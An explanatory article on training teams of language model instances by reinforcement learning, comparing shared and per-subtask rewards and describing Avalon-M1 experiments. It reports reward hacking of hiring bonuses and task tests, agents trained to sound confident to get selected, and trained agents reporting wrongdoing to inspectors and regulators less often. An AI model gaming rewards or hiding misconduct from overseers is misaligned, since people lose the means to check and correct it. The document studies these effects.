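# Local subtask rewards for subagents and their consistency with the system's objective

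## How a team of model instances is trained, and where rewards can attach

A local subtask reward is a training score that one member of a team of large language model instances receives for its own part of a shared task, separate from the score for the team's final result. One instance, the orchestrator, splits the task into subtasks, assigns them and combines the results. The others, called subagents or workers, each carry out one subtask and send back what they found or made.

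Developers train these teams by reinforcement learning. The team attempts many tasks, a check or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. When a model works alone, the developer can simply score its answer. With a team, the developer can either give every instance the score of the final output, which is a shared reward, or give an instance a local reward for its own piece. In both cases, the developer wants a high expected score for the final output of the whole system. This is the system objective, and a local reward is only a proxy for it.

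### How an orchestrator delegates

In Anthropic's Research feature for its Claude models, a lead agent analyses the user's request, devises a strategy and launches several subagents that search for information in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents that together reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

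The orchestrator often creates its subagents during the task, so their number and jobs are not fixed in advance. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, each new subagent comes with a role description, an underlying model, a set of tools and a local context, which is the text it starts from. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, built such a system for web research. Their orchestrator writes each subagent a brief with a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still open. The subagent searches in its own context and returns a report with its findings, citations and remaining uncertainties. After a checking step, the orchestrator receives only this report, not the search behind it. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but a mistake made deep in a subagent's search may reach the orchestrator as a single, confidently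 stated claim.

In this system the orchestrator and the subagents are the same model under different instructions. Any change to the model's parameters therefore changes both.

Delegation does not automatically improve results. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts, Wu and colleagues' starting model scored 59% working alone and 58% with subagents. After training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents. Most of that gain came from first training the model on worked examples, and the reinforcement learning that followed added about a point.

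Suppose a user asks which of three drugs had the lowest patient dropout rate in its final-stage trial. The orchestrator assigns one subagent to each drug. The true figures are 6% for drug A, 19% for drug B and 12% for drug C, so the right answer is drug A.

### From scored attempts to an updated model

Training on this question starts with several attempts at it. One complete recorded attempt, including the text that every instance wrote, is a rollout. A language model draws its words at random from its own probabilities, so rollouts of the same question differ. Wu and colleagues run four per question, and each scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Four rollouts of the drug question might look like this:

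| Rollout | Report on A | Report on B | Report on C | Final answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 19% | 12% | A | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 6% | 9% (wrong) | 12% | A | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 6% | 19% | 2% (wrong) | C | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 16% (wrong) | 19% | 12% | C | 0 | −1 |

A score of 1 carries little information on a question that the team gets right every time. The training procedure therefore compares each rollout with the others on the same question, and the result of the comparison is the advantage:

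A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the rollout's score, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated across the whole group. Here the mean is 0.5, and every score differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A success gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a failure gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

This method, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has since become the default in most of the multi-agent papers covered by Zhang (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 works.

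Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. If only one of the four rollouts had succeeded, the success would get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success moves the model further than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) links to tasks that are too easy or too hard. Some developers leave the division out. The training method in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only subtracts the mean, which would give +0.5 and −0.5 when two of the four rollouts succeed.

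For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote, the training procedure computes the parameter change that would make that token more likely, then multiplies it by the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses the change. Each token contributes roughly A × ∇ log π(token | preceding text), where A is the advantage, π is the probability the model gives the token, and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. Practical versions also limit how far the model can move in one step or drift from a reference copy. Text from a search engine or web page contributes no term to the update, since the model did not write it.

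All the tokens in one response get the same advantage, so a wrong step in a successful answer gets as much credit as the insight that made the answer succeed.

### Credit for other instances' work

Now suppose the developer gives every instance the shared reward. In rollout 2, the drug B subagent wrongly reports 9%, perhaps taking the number from an earlier, smaller trial. Drug A still has the lowest figure, so the team succeeds and the wrong report gets +1. In rollout 3, the drug A subagent finds the right number and cites it properly, but the drug C subagent reports 2%. The orchestrator therefore names drug C, and the good report on drug A gets −1.

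Across the whole group, the update pushes the drug B subagent towards the wrong figure. Its correct figure appears in rollouts 1, 3 and 4 and receives +1, −1 and −1, while its wrong figure appears once and receives +1. Over many more rollouts, the influence of the other subagents would tend to average out, but the signal about the drug B figure's accuracy would stay weak because that figure seldom decides the answer.

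The credit assignment problem is to work out which of many actions caused a single score given at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, traces how it grew. When developers first trained chat models on human preferences, around 2022, a response was perhaps 500 tokens long. Reasoning models, trained on whether the final answer was correct, could write 30,000 tokens or more on hard mathematics. Models that browse and use tools now take 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely use hundreds of thousands of tokens. When a run fails, dozens of correct actions get the same penalty as the one bad tool call that caused the failure. In a team, an instance may also be rewarded or penalized for a score that another instance's action decided.

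Results from Wu and colleagues show some sign of damage outside invented examples. When they trained the orchestrator and subagents together on shared credit, the proportion of subagent reports that a judging model rated helpful fell from 27% to 21%, and the proportion it rated harmful rose slightly, from 12.9% to 13.8%.

### Where a reward can attach

A developer can respond by changing who receives a score. In the drug example, the simplest option is to train only the orchestrator, which gets the advantage for the final answer while the subagents aren't trained. With a shared reward, all four instances get that advantage. The developer can also score each instance separately, so that the drug A subagent is rewarded for a good report on drug A regardless of the team's final answer. Zhang's survey of teams distinguishes eight units that can receive a reward, from the whole team down to a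 single token. Many systems mix several kinds of reward, and in every case that Zhang reviewed, the developers chose the weights by hand.

Separate scores can come from verifiable or judged rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as a unit test for code or a match against a known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, which is 1 if the check finds the model's answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. A judged reward comes from a model or a person assessing the work. The Kimi Team use rule-based checks for tasks with verifiable solutions and judging models for general-purpose tasks, where helpfulness or the right level of detail matters. They vary the judges' criteria to make it harder for a model to raise its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is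 called reward hacking.

The check is often the harder of the two to supply for subtasks. A training set normally comes with an answer to each question but not to the subtasks, because the orchestrator invents those during the rollout. If the stored reference answer is "drug A", there is still no stored figure for the dropout rate of drug B. Code is easier when the subtask comes with its own tests, but a research report usually needs a judge.

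Wu and colleagues use a judge to label subagent reports as helpful, harmful, or neutral. The judge receives the original question, the reference answer, the subagent's brief and report, and excerpts from what the subagent's tools returned. It is not given the team's final answer or told whether that answer was right. A report is helpful if it supplies supported information that advances the research, which includes ruling out a plausible wrong candidate, and harmful if it makes a confident and materially misleading claim. All other reports are neutral, including those that guess the right answer without evidence, as is any report for which the judge's confidence in its verdict is below 0.8.

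The two sources of reward are less distinct than their names suggest. Wu and colleagues also use a language model to mark the final answers, but there the model decides whether an answer means the same as the reference, which is much closer to a fixed check than to a verdict on whether a report was useful. A developer can also measure an instance's contribution to the outcome, in effect by estimating how the team would have scored without that instance's particular output.

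### Kimi K2.5: rewarding only the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5 is the clearest public example of training the orchestrator alone. The model can direct up to 100 subagents across 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Kimi's launch announcement. While the orchestrator trains, its subagents run on frozen earlier snapshots of the model. Their reports enter the orchestrator's rollout as observations, much like search results. Training assigns no advantage to the subagents' text, so credit doesn't have to be divided among them.

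The Kimi Team say they chose this design because credit is ambiguous and training all the parts at once is unstable. They note that some subagents may make mistakes even when the final answer is correct, and some may work correctly even when it is wrong. The orchestrator still has a credit problem. If it creates a subagent and the run succeeds, the rollout does not show whether the run would have succeeded without one.

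The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (rate of finished subtasks) + (score of the final result)

The developers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The bonus for creating subagents is meant to counter what the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. That bonus alone would encourage reward hacking, since an orchestrator could collect it by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this. Both weights shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

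The finish bonus is easy to mistake for a local reward to the subagents. It depends on how the subtasks went, but it goes to the instance that assigned them, and what it teaches is to hand out work that a subagent can complete. Kept at full strength it would presumably favour easy subtasks over useful ones, which is a good reason to phase it out. (One table in Zhang's survey of teams credits Kimi with a signal for each subagent. Moonshot's own report rules that out for this training, because the subagents stay frozen.)

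On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the finished system scored 79.0, compared with 72.7 for the same model working alone, and ran up to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons are between a whole team and a single agent, so they do not measure the effect of the finish bonus or of the freezing.

Wu and colleagues object that freezing the subagents prevents the two roles from adapting to each other. They add that if the updated model later fills both roles, the orchestrator works with different subagents from those it trained with. In their own test, training only the orchestrator lowered accuracy on BrowseComp from 72.5% to 70.4%. A version that also trained the subagents, and used the judge's labels to filter the credit they received, reached 73.5%. These are small differences on one benchmark, and the test omitted Kimi's two bonuses, so it is only weak evidence against Moonshot's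 design.

### Two questions about local rewards

If developers want to train the subagents without making each one's reward depend on how well the others happen to do, they need some form of separate score. Such a score may not serve the system objective. Rewarding the drug B subagent for an exact figure may lead it to search at length for a number that cannot change the answer, and a judge that favors thorough reports may reward length that buries the one figure the orchestrator needs.

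The other question is what the subagent learns to pursue. Under the shared reward, it gains from anything that raises the final score, including a slanted report that steers the orchestrator towards the answer the subagent expects to be right. A local reward that checks only the dropout figure gives no credit for such steering. But the orchestrator is still trained on the final result and still writes the briefs. If every role shares one set of parameters, the orchestrator's updates also change the subagents. This leaves open whether a local reward limits what each instance is trained to pursue, or whether the team's outcome still shapes it through the orchestrator.

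## One shared reward for every instance

A developer who fears that a local reward will lead a subagent away from the system objective can give every instance only the shared reward. An instance can then raise its reward only by raising the team's score, and the signal is gradient-correct, meaning that each instance's average update equals the gradient of the system objective. The developer also doesn't need a judge for the subtasks the orchestrator creates along the way.

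Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a joint reward because individual rewards need a complex design for each agent. Someone has to decide how to reward a good planner or a good checker, often by hand and with little justification, and the resulting incentives may conflict. They also worry that when each agent learns from its own reward, its teammates keep changing while it learns, and the process is not guaranteed to settle. Under a joint reward the teammates still change, but every update is meant to increase that shared reward.

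The MAGRPO method subtracts the group's mean score from each team's score and uses the result as the advantage for every agent on that team. In one experiment, two small models summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one at length. The reward depended on the lengths of the two summaries and the ratio between them, how much vocabulary they shared, and their use of transition words. The length ratio depends on both summaries, so there is no obvious way to divide that part of the score between the models. After training, the pair scored 94.5% on this measure, against 23.2% for two untrained models working in parallel. This shows that a joint reward can train a pair of models to write together, but because all the baselines were untrained, it doesn't show that individual rewards would have done worse.

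### Help outside the assignment

An instance can help its team in ways that its instructions never mention, and a shared reward covers that help automatically. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, built a task in which such help decides everything. Each of four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any one of them submits all four numbers in order. The agents are copies of one small model with no orchestrator, and they share information only by sending messages and choosing to read them. The shared reward is

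R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. When a team succeeds using half its allowance, every member earns 0.875. In the comparison condition, an agent earned a reward only if its own submitted list was correct.

Teams succeeded 93% of the time under the shared reward and 13% under the individual reward. Under the individual reward, an agent earned nothing by sending its number, because the number was useful only to its teammates. As training went on, more agents read their messages before sending anything, and many eventually never sent their number. Under the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on a routine in which each agent broadcast its number once.

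Jha and colleagues also compared the two rewards on a maze search, which any agent can complete alone, and found no significant difference. They trained small models on two tasks, with one run per condition, so the size of the gap on the number task could change if the experiment were repeated.

The individual reward in this experiment also differed from a subtask reward because it scored each agent on the whole job. A developer who anticipated the problem could have rewarded each agent for sending its number, and in a system with an orchestrator, sending back a report is the subtask. The result is therefore evidence against local rewards that omit some necessary kind of help, but a developer may not know in advance which kinds are necessary.

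Outsiders can repeat the number task for roughly $50. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from the company that hosts many open models, gives a recipe that takes about five hours on two data-centre chips. The team's success rate in training rose from 6.56% to 82.34% over 75 updates, while the tokens it wrote per attempt fell by 37.4%, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment. The trained team solved 26 of 32 problems it had not seen in training. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem reached 37.5% and used about thirteen times as many tokens, according to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary. These figures confirm that a shared reward can teach the exchange, but they compare a trained team with an untrained one, not shared rewards with individual ones. Jha and colleagues make that second comparison.

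### Avalon-M1: one advantage for a whole organisation

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried a shared reward at a larger scale than four copies of a tiny model exchanging numbers, and closer to that of a team that writes software for hours. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time, for 200 steps across 147 environments, including software projects, financial trading, mathematics and research tasks.

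The system's orchestrator, called the CEO, reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, giving each one a role, a description and a set of tools. It can fire them and hire others as the work proceeds. All of them run on the same weights, so a "Quantitative Analyst" differs from a "Data Engineer" only in the text in its context. The specialists stay for the whole task instead of ending after one report. They share files, post to channels on a message board and can read one another's full working record.

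The reward is the total that all members of the organisation earned from the environment before the run ended. The training procedure converts this total into an advantage in the usual way, using groups of 16 rollouts, and gives that advantage to every token that every member wrote, so a specialist that fixed the central bug gets the same advantage as one that mostly posted thumbs-up reactions.

Each run also has a time cap, which rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. Zarov and colleagues added it because a shared reward alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel. One agent working slowly earns the same reward as nine working together if they reach the same score. When time is limited and tasks give credit for partial progress, a team that divides the work well can earn more.

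Zarov and colleagues subtracted penalties from the task score for malformed tool calls, failed tool calls, and hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. The hiring penalty works much like Kimi's bonus for creating subagents and has the same weakness, since an extra specialist may add nothing to the result. Sharing the reward prevents a conflict between an instance and its team, but the reward still has every fault of the task score, so the team can exploit a bad test together. Nearly all the public environments that Zarov and colleagues adopted had problems at first, including reward hacking and incomplete task descriptions.

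### Gains over a single agent

Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. That average covers organisations with up to two, four or eight hires, but also the model working alone, so part of the rise may reflect a better individual worker. The effect of organisation shows up more clearly when the same trained model attempts the same tasks in different ways:

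| Benchmark | One agent | CEO with up to eight hires | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents, best answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard-to-find facts) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
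| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software repair) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

The eight-hire organisation beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. It did not help on coding. A smaller organisation with two hires did reach 35.3% on the software-repair test, but that test has only 51 tasks.

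A single agent scored 38.8% on the proofs, almost exactly what the organisation scored, when it could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the whole organisation. This makes the organisation's proof result much less impressive. Across the benchmarks where organisations beat the ordinary single agent, the extra tokens alone recovered about four fifths of the gain. Organisations had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar average scores in about a third of the time that the long-thinking single agent needed, excluding delays from busy servers.

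None of these comparisons includes a scheme that gives each agent its own credit. Zarov and colleagues present their recipe as a baseline for testing such schemes. They also lacked the computing budget to train a single agent on the same environments for comparison. Avalon-M1 therefore shows that a useful organisation of nine agents can be trained without per-agent credit, though per-agent credit may still work better.

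The organisations did change in ways that fit the argument about unforeseen help. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%, and the share with at least one review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. In one task the team had to rewrite functions missing from a software library and was stuck below full marks. The test engineer traced one failure to a colleague's code and suggested a fix. The colleague made the change, and the score reached 36 out of 37. A reward for the test engineer's own subtask might have covered that diagnosis, depending on how it was worded, whereas the shared reward covered it regardless.

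### Reporting to people outside the team

A reward for everything that helps the team gives no credit for actions that help only people outside it. Zarov and colleagues tested checkpoints of the model in three simulated scenarios, running each scenario 30 times per checkpoint.

In one, the agents could take control away from a human committee, but none of the 2,400 agents did. At step 50 of training, every run included at least one report of concern to an independent inspector. From step 100 on, at most 7% of runs did.

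In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed the model to join an attack on a model hosting service so that the group could get credit for an evaluation task it couldn't solve. No agent joined in, but the proportion of runs in which an agent alerted the evaluations team fell from 77% at step 50 to between 0% and 3% from step 150 on. For most of training, agents still considered raising the alarm in nearly every run, but by the last checkpoint the proportion of runs in which any agent considered it had fallen to 70%.

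The remaining scenario asked engineers to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every checkpoint. The proportion who also told the regulator fell from 68% to a low of 36%, returned to 68% at step 190, and ended at 53%. The change from the start of the run to the end was not significant.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. The explanation is plausible, and it would apply to local rewards too, because a subagent scored only on the accuracy of a dropout figure earns nothing by contacting a regulator. Telling how much of the decline comes from sharing the reward would require a matching run with local rewards or with a single agent. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had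 other options.

### Free-riding

The classic objection to a shared reward is that a team member can free-ride, collecting the reward while leaving the work to others. In the drug example, the drug B subagent could skip its search, guess, and still collect the reward whenever the team names drug A.

The comparison with lazy colleagues is slightly misleading, however, because a person who slacks off saves their own effort, while an instance under a fully shared reward gains nothing for itself alone by doing less. Jha and colleagues do penalize token use, but the penalty applies to the whole team, so an agent that stays silent to save tokens benefits only if the team can do without its message. In their number task, the agents that took from their teammates and gave nothing back were the ones with individual rewards.

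Under a shared reward, an instance may never learn to do its part well, because its part rarely changes the score. Suppose the team in the drug example succeeds 80% of the time when the drug B subagent searches carefully and 78% of the time when it guesses. That gap would equal two standard errors only after about 3,300 rollouts of each kind. If guessing cut the success rate to 60%, about 40 of each kind would be enough. Training updates have to average over the same noise, so with too few rollouts, whether the subagent learns to search or to guess is partly luck.

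This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues' subagents wrote fewer helpful reports after training on shared credit. The evidence from Avalon-M1 is harder to interpret. In its long tasks, doubling the number of specialists increased the lines of code written by only about a third. Some specialists may have been idle, or there may have been no more code to write, since many of those tasks had a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing program. Output grew faster with team size on open-ended tasks.

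Training on a shared reward also doesn't seem to produce a generally cooperative model. Zarov and colleagues had their checkpoints play a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much of its money to put into a common pot. Contributions peaked at 81% halfway through training, fell to 31% and ended at about half, roughly where they had been at step 50. When players could punish one another for holding back, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training, so the model's willingness to contribute depended heavily on the rules of the game.

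### Noise, and the replies to it

Noise is the more serious objection, and it gets worse as systems grow. Zarov and colleagues list three sources of noise in their training. Episodes can run to millions of tokens, most of which have little to do with the outcome. Several agents share each score. The training also uses 147 environments, so each kind of task makes up only a small part of every batch.

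One response is to use more data. Zarov and colleagues started with 200 groups of rollouts per update and went up to 900. With more rollouts, the influence of an instance's teammates averages out more fully. This works but takes a lot of compute, and they would expect batches larger than 900 groups to help further. They say it is unclear whether the approach alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

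Curricula, which control what the model practises and when, make better use of the same budget. Avalon-M1 began with shorter runs, where the credit is spread over less text. The training procedure favoured environments where scores were changing quickly and, within them, tasks on which rollouts had recently received very different scores. It also dropped any group whose rollouts all scored the same.

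Sharing one set of weights also helps. If nine instances had nine separate models, each would have to infer its own contribution from its own experience. With shared weights, training on one specialist's rollout changes all of them, and no instance has a separate policy that could become idle unnoticed. Zarov and colleagues point to earlier experiments on the video game StarCraft, in which agents with shared parameters and only a team reward performed as well as methods designed to divide credit. The protection is incomplete because the same weights can produce different behaviour in different roles, which is how the specialists specialise. A model could in principle learn to do little whenever it is in a role that seldom affects the outcome.

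That last reply is also unavailable to developers who want a different model for each role. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train a main agent and a search subagent as separate models, and they keep only part of the shared reward. Provided that its output has a valid format, the subagent receives

reward = 0.1 + 0.4 × (final answer correct) + 0.5 × (judge's score for the subtask)

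They argue that putting too much weight on the final answer penalises a subagent for failures elsewhere, while putting too much on the judge's score lets it raise that score without helping the team. Their compromise can still reward a poor report more than a good one. If the judge scores reports from 0 to 1, a good report scored 0.7 in a team that fails earns 0.1 + 0 + 0.35 = 0.45, while a poor report scored 0.2 in a team that succeeds earns 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. The good report would earn more only if the judge scored it more than 0.8 above the poor one.

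Training both models this way beat training only the main agent with a frozen subagent on all three benchmarks Hong and colleagues used. They call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial but report no runs with other weights, so their results don't show whether the subagent needed the judge's half of the reward, the team's share, or both.

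## Rewarding each instance for its contribution to the outcome

Hong and colleagues needed a judge because the final score alone carries little information about one subagent's work. A developer can do without a judge by estimating what the team would have scored without that subagent, subtracting that from the team's actual score, and rewarding the subagent with the difference.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied large collections of simple reinforcement learners, such as the routers in a communication network. They asked how to reward each learner so that pursuing its own reward also raises the whole system's score. A bad choice of reward can produce a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent's gain lowers the total. Unlike a regulator, who has to work around people's existing goals, the designer of an artificial system can choose all of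 the agents' goals.

### Factored and learnable rewards

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, look for individual rewards that are both factored and learnable. A reward is factored if, with the other agents' actions held fixed, it rises exactly when the system's score rises. It is learnable if it responds strongly to the agent's own action and weakly to everyone else's. For any two actions the agent might take,

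learnability = difference in average reward between the two actions / typical spread of the reward for a given action

The shared reward is factored because every agent's reward is the system's score. Its learnability is poor and gets worse as the team grows, because each added teammate adds variation to the reward.

Tumer and Wolpert's solution is the difference utility:

U(z) = G(z) − D(z without i)

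Here z is the list of what all the agents did, G is the system's score, and D can be any function that ignores agent i's action. To see why this reward is factored, suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while the others stay as they are. D does not change, so

U(b) − U(a) = [G(b) − D] − [G(a) − D] = G(b) − G(a)

The designer can therefore choose D purely to reduce noise. Under mild approximations, the best choice is the average score over all the actions agent i might have taken, given what the others did. That average is often hard to compute. The Wonderful Life Utility is easier to compute because it replaces agent i's action with one fixed action and subtracts the resulting score. It is named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. Any fixed action gives a factored reward, including "do nothing".

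In the drug example, the fixed action could be to send no report. Assume that the orchestrator then names the drug with the lowest figure among the reports it does have. The four rollouts from the drug question give these credits:

| Rollout | Error | Team's score | Credit for report on A | Credit for report on B | Credit for report on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B reported as 9% | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
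| 3 | C reported as 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A reported as 16% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The wrong report on drug B in rollout 2 no longer gets credit for a success it didn't contribute to. In rollout 3, only the drug C subagent is penalized, because its error decided the answer. In rollout 4, the drug A subagent gets zero even though its report is wrong, because deleting the report leaves the orchestrator with only B and C to choose from and the team still fails. The drug C subagent gets −1 even though its report is correct, because without it the orchestrator would have named drug A by default. Averaging still favours the correct figure for drug C, which gets −1/3 over the three rollouts in which it appears, while the wrong figure gets −1. The drug B subagent gets zero every time, so its reward no longer favours the wrong figure but doesn't favour the right one either.

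### Why no reward is perfect on both counts

Tumer and Wolpert note that a system generally can't both be factored and have infinite learnability for all its agents. Infinite learnability would require each agent's reward to depend only on its own action. Such a reward always ranks the agent's actions in the same order, but the order that serves the system can depend on what the other agents do.

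The report on drug C could give the true figure, 12%, or a false one, 17%. If the orchestrator has the right figure for drug A, 6%, both reports lead to the right answer, so a factored reward must be the same for both. If the orchestrator has the wrong figure for drug A, 16%, only the false report leads to the right answer, so a factored reward must be higher for the false report. A reward that depends only on the drug C report cannot meet both requirements.

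Checking the drug C figure against the truth therefore gives a reward that is perfectly learnable but not factored. The reward may still have ranking alignment, a weaker property that concerns only expected system scores. Most developers would surely prefer the check here, since they wouldn't want a subagent to invent a number that happens to cancel out another subagent's error.

Early experiments with difference utilities produced large gains. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave each of 20 learners one item to place in a bin. The goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, learners given the shared reward used 7.84 bins on average, while those given the Wonderful Life Utility used 3.32. Tumer and Wolpert had up to 1,000 learners each decide whether to include one faulty device in a group, with the goal of making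 the devices' errors cancel out. Learners given the shared reward did worse than a simple search procedure, while those given the averaged difference utility outperformed the search by up to a factor of twenty.

Those learners had at most a few dozen actions to choose from and could try them repeatedly. A language model may never write the same report twice, so it has to learn through the gradient updates described earlier, where the size of each reward matters as well as its rank.

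### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) works out which signals are safe for this kind of training. When an instance writes output a and receives signal X, training updates it along X × ∇ log π(a). The shared reward is gradient-correct, meaning that these updates average to the gradient of the system objective.

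Now subtract a baseline b that does not depend on a. The subtraction changes the average update by the following amount, with the sum running over all outputs the instance might have written:

Σ π(a) × ∇ log π(a) × b = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇ Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π × ∇ log π = ∇π. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

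For example, an instance might report the right figure with probability 0.75 and a wrong one with probability 0.25, with training adjusting the first probability directly. The slope of the log-probability is then 1/0.75 for the right figure and −1/0.25 for the wrong one. Weighted by probability, a baseline of 0.5 contributes 0.75 × (1/0.75) × 0.5 = 0.5 from the right figure and 0.25 × (−1/0.25) × 0.5 = −0.5 from the wrong one, so the two contributions cancel.

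The baseline may use the question, the other instances' outputs or fresh random draws, as long as its expected value doesn't depend on the instance's own output. So it can't safely use the work of a later instance that has read that output. An inaccurate baseline, such as an untrained model's estimate of the team's score, still leaves the average update correct, though it may make individual updates noisier.

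The shared reward minus such a baseline is a contribution signal. On average, it trains an instance in exactly the same way as the shared reward, including any incentive to steer the orchestrator, so its only possible advantage is lower noise. Developers already subtract the group mean, which removes the noise from question difficulty. A contribution signal can also remove the noise from how well the instance's teammates happened to perform in that rollout.

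### Paying only the selected instance

Some teams have several instances attempt the same job and use one of the results. For example, an orchestrator might ask two subagents for the same software patch and submit the one that looks better. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the subagent whose patch is submitted, a rule they call winner-take-all, is not gradient-correct, though a developer might think it fair.

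In the paper's example, a router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Agent 1's contribution is the team's average score minus the score the team would get if agent 1 were absent and the router had to use agent 2's answer.

| Who is right | Average shared reward | Average winner-take-all pay to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
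|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both agents are right, the team would still score 1 without agent 1, so agent 1 contributes nothing. Winner-take-all still gives it a reward of 0.8, all of which agent 2 would otherwise have received. When only agent 1 is right, the team would score 0 without it, and its reward equals its contribution. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1's presence lowers the team's average score from 1 to 0.2, a contribution of −0.8. Winner-take-all gives agent 1 a reward of 0, which is too high. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the displaced reward.

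Rewarding an agent beyond its contribution does no harm if the agent can't change its chance of being selected. With the selection probabilities fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, a right answer would raise agent 1's expected reward by 0.8 over a wrong one under either rule, so it would learn the same thing. The harm arises when an agent can change these probabilities. Suppose agent 1 adopts a more confident tone, which raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9 without improving its answers. Its expected winner-take-all reward rises by 0.1 when it is right and stays the same when it is wrong. Its contribution stays at zero when both agents are right, rises by 0.1 when only agent 1 is right, and falls by 0.1 when only agent 2 is right. If agent 2 is usually the one who is right when they disagree, winner-take-all trains agent 1 to sound confident even though this makes the team right less often.

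The general proof follows the same logic. The system objective is the sum of the rewards that all the agents expect to earn from being selected. Winner-take-all trains each agent on the gradient of its own share and ignores the effect on the other shares, so its bias is exactly the reward that the agent takes from its competitors. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. Ben-Gal and Tong also trained agents in eight small simulated systems where they could calculate every gradient exactly. Winner-take-all did worse than the shared reward in all eight, achieving 85% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 99% for the shared reward.

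### Contribution depends on who else is present

Ben-Gal and Tong show that if agents interact, it is impossible to give each agent one number for its contribution so that the numbers for every group add up to what that group can achieve. Suppose two agents each score 0 alone and score 1 together. Each agent's number would have to be 0 to match its score alone, but the two numbers would also have to add up to 1.

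An agent's contribution has to depend on which agents are already present. When agent i joins group S, it contributes v(S with i) − v(S), where v(S) is the value of group S. In the example, each agent contributes 0 when it comes first and 1 when it joins the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Each agent comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

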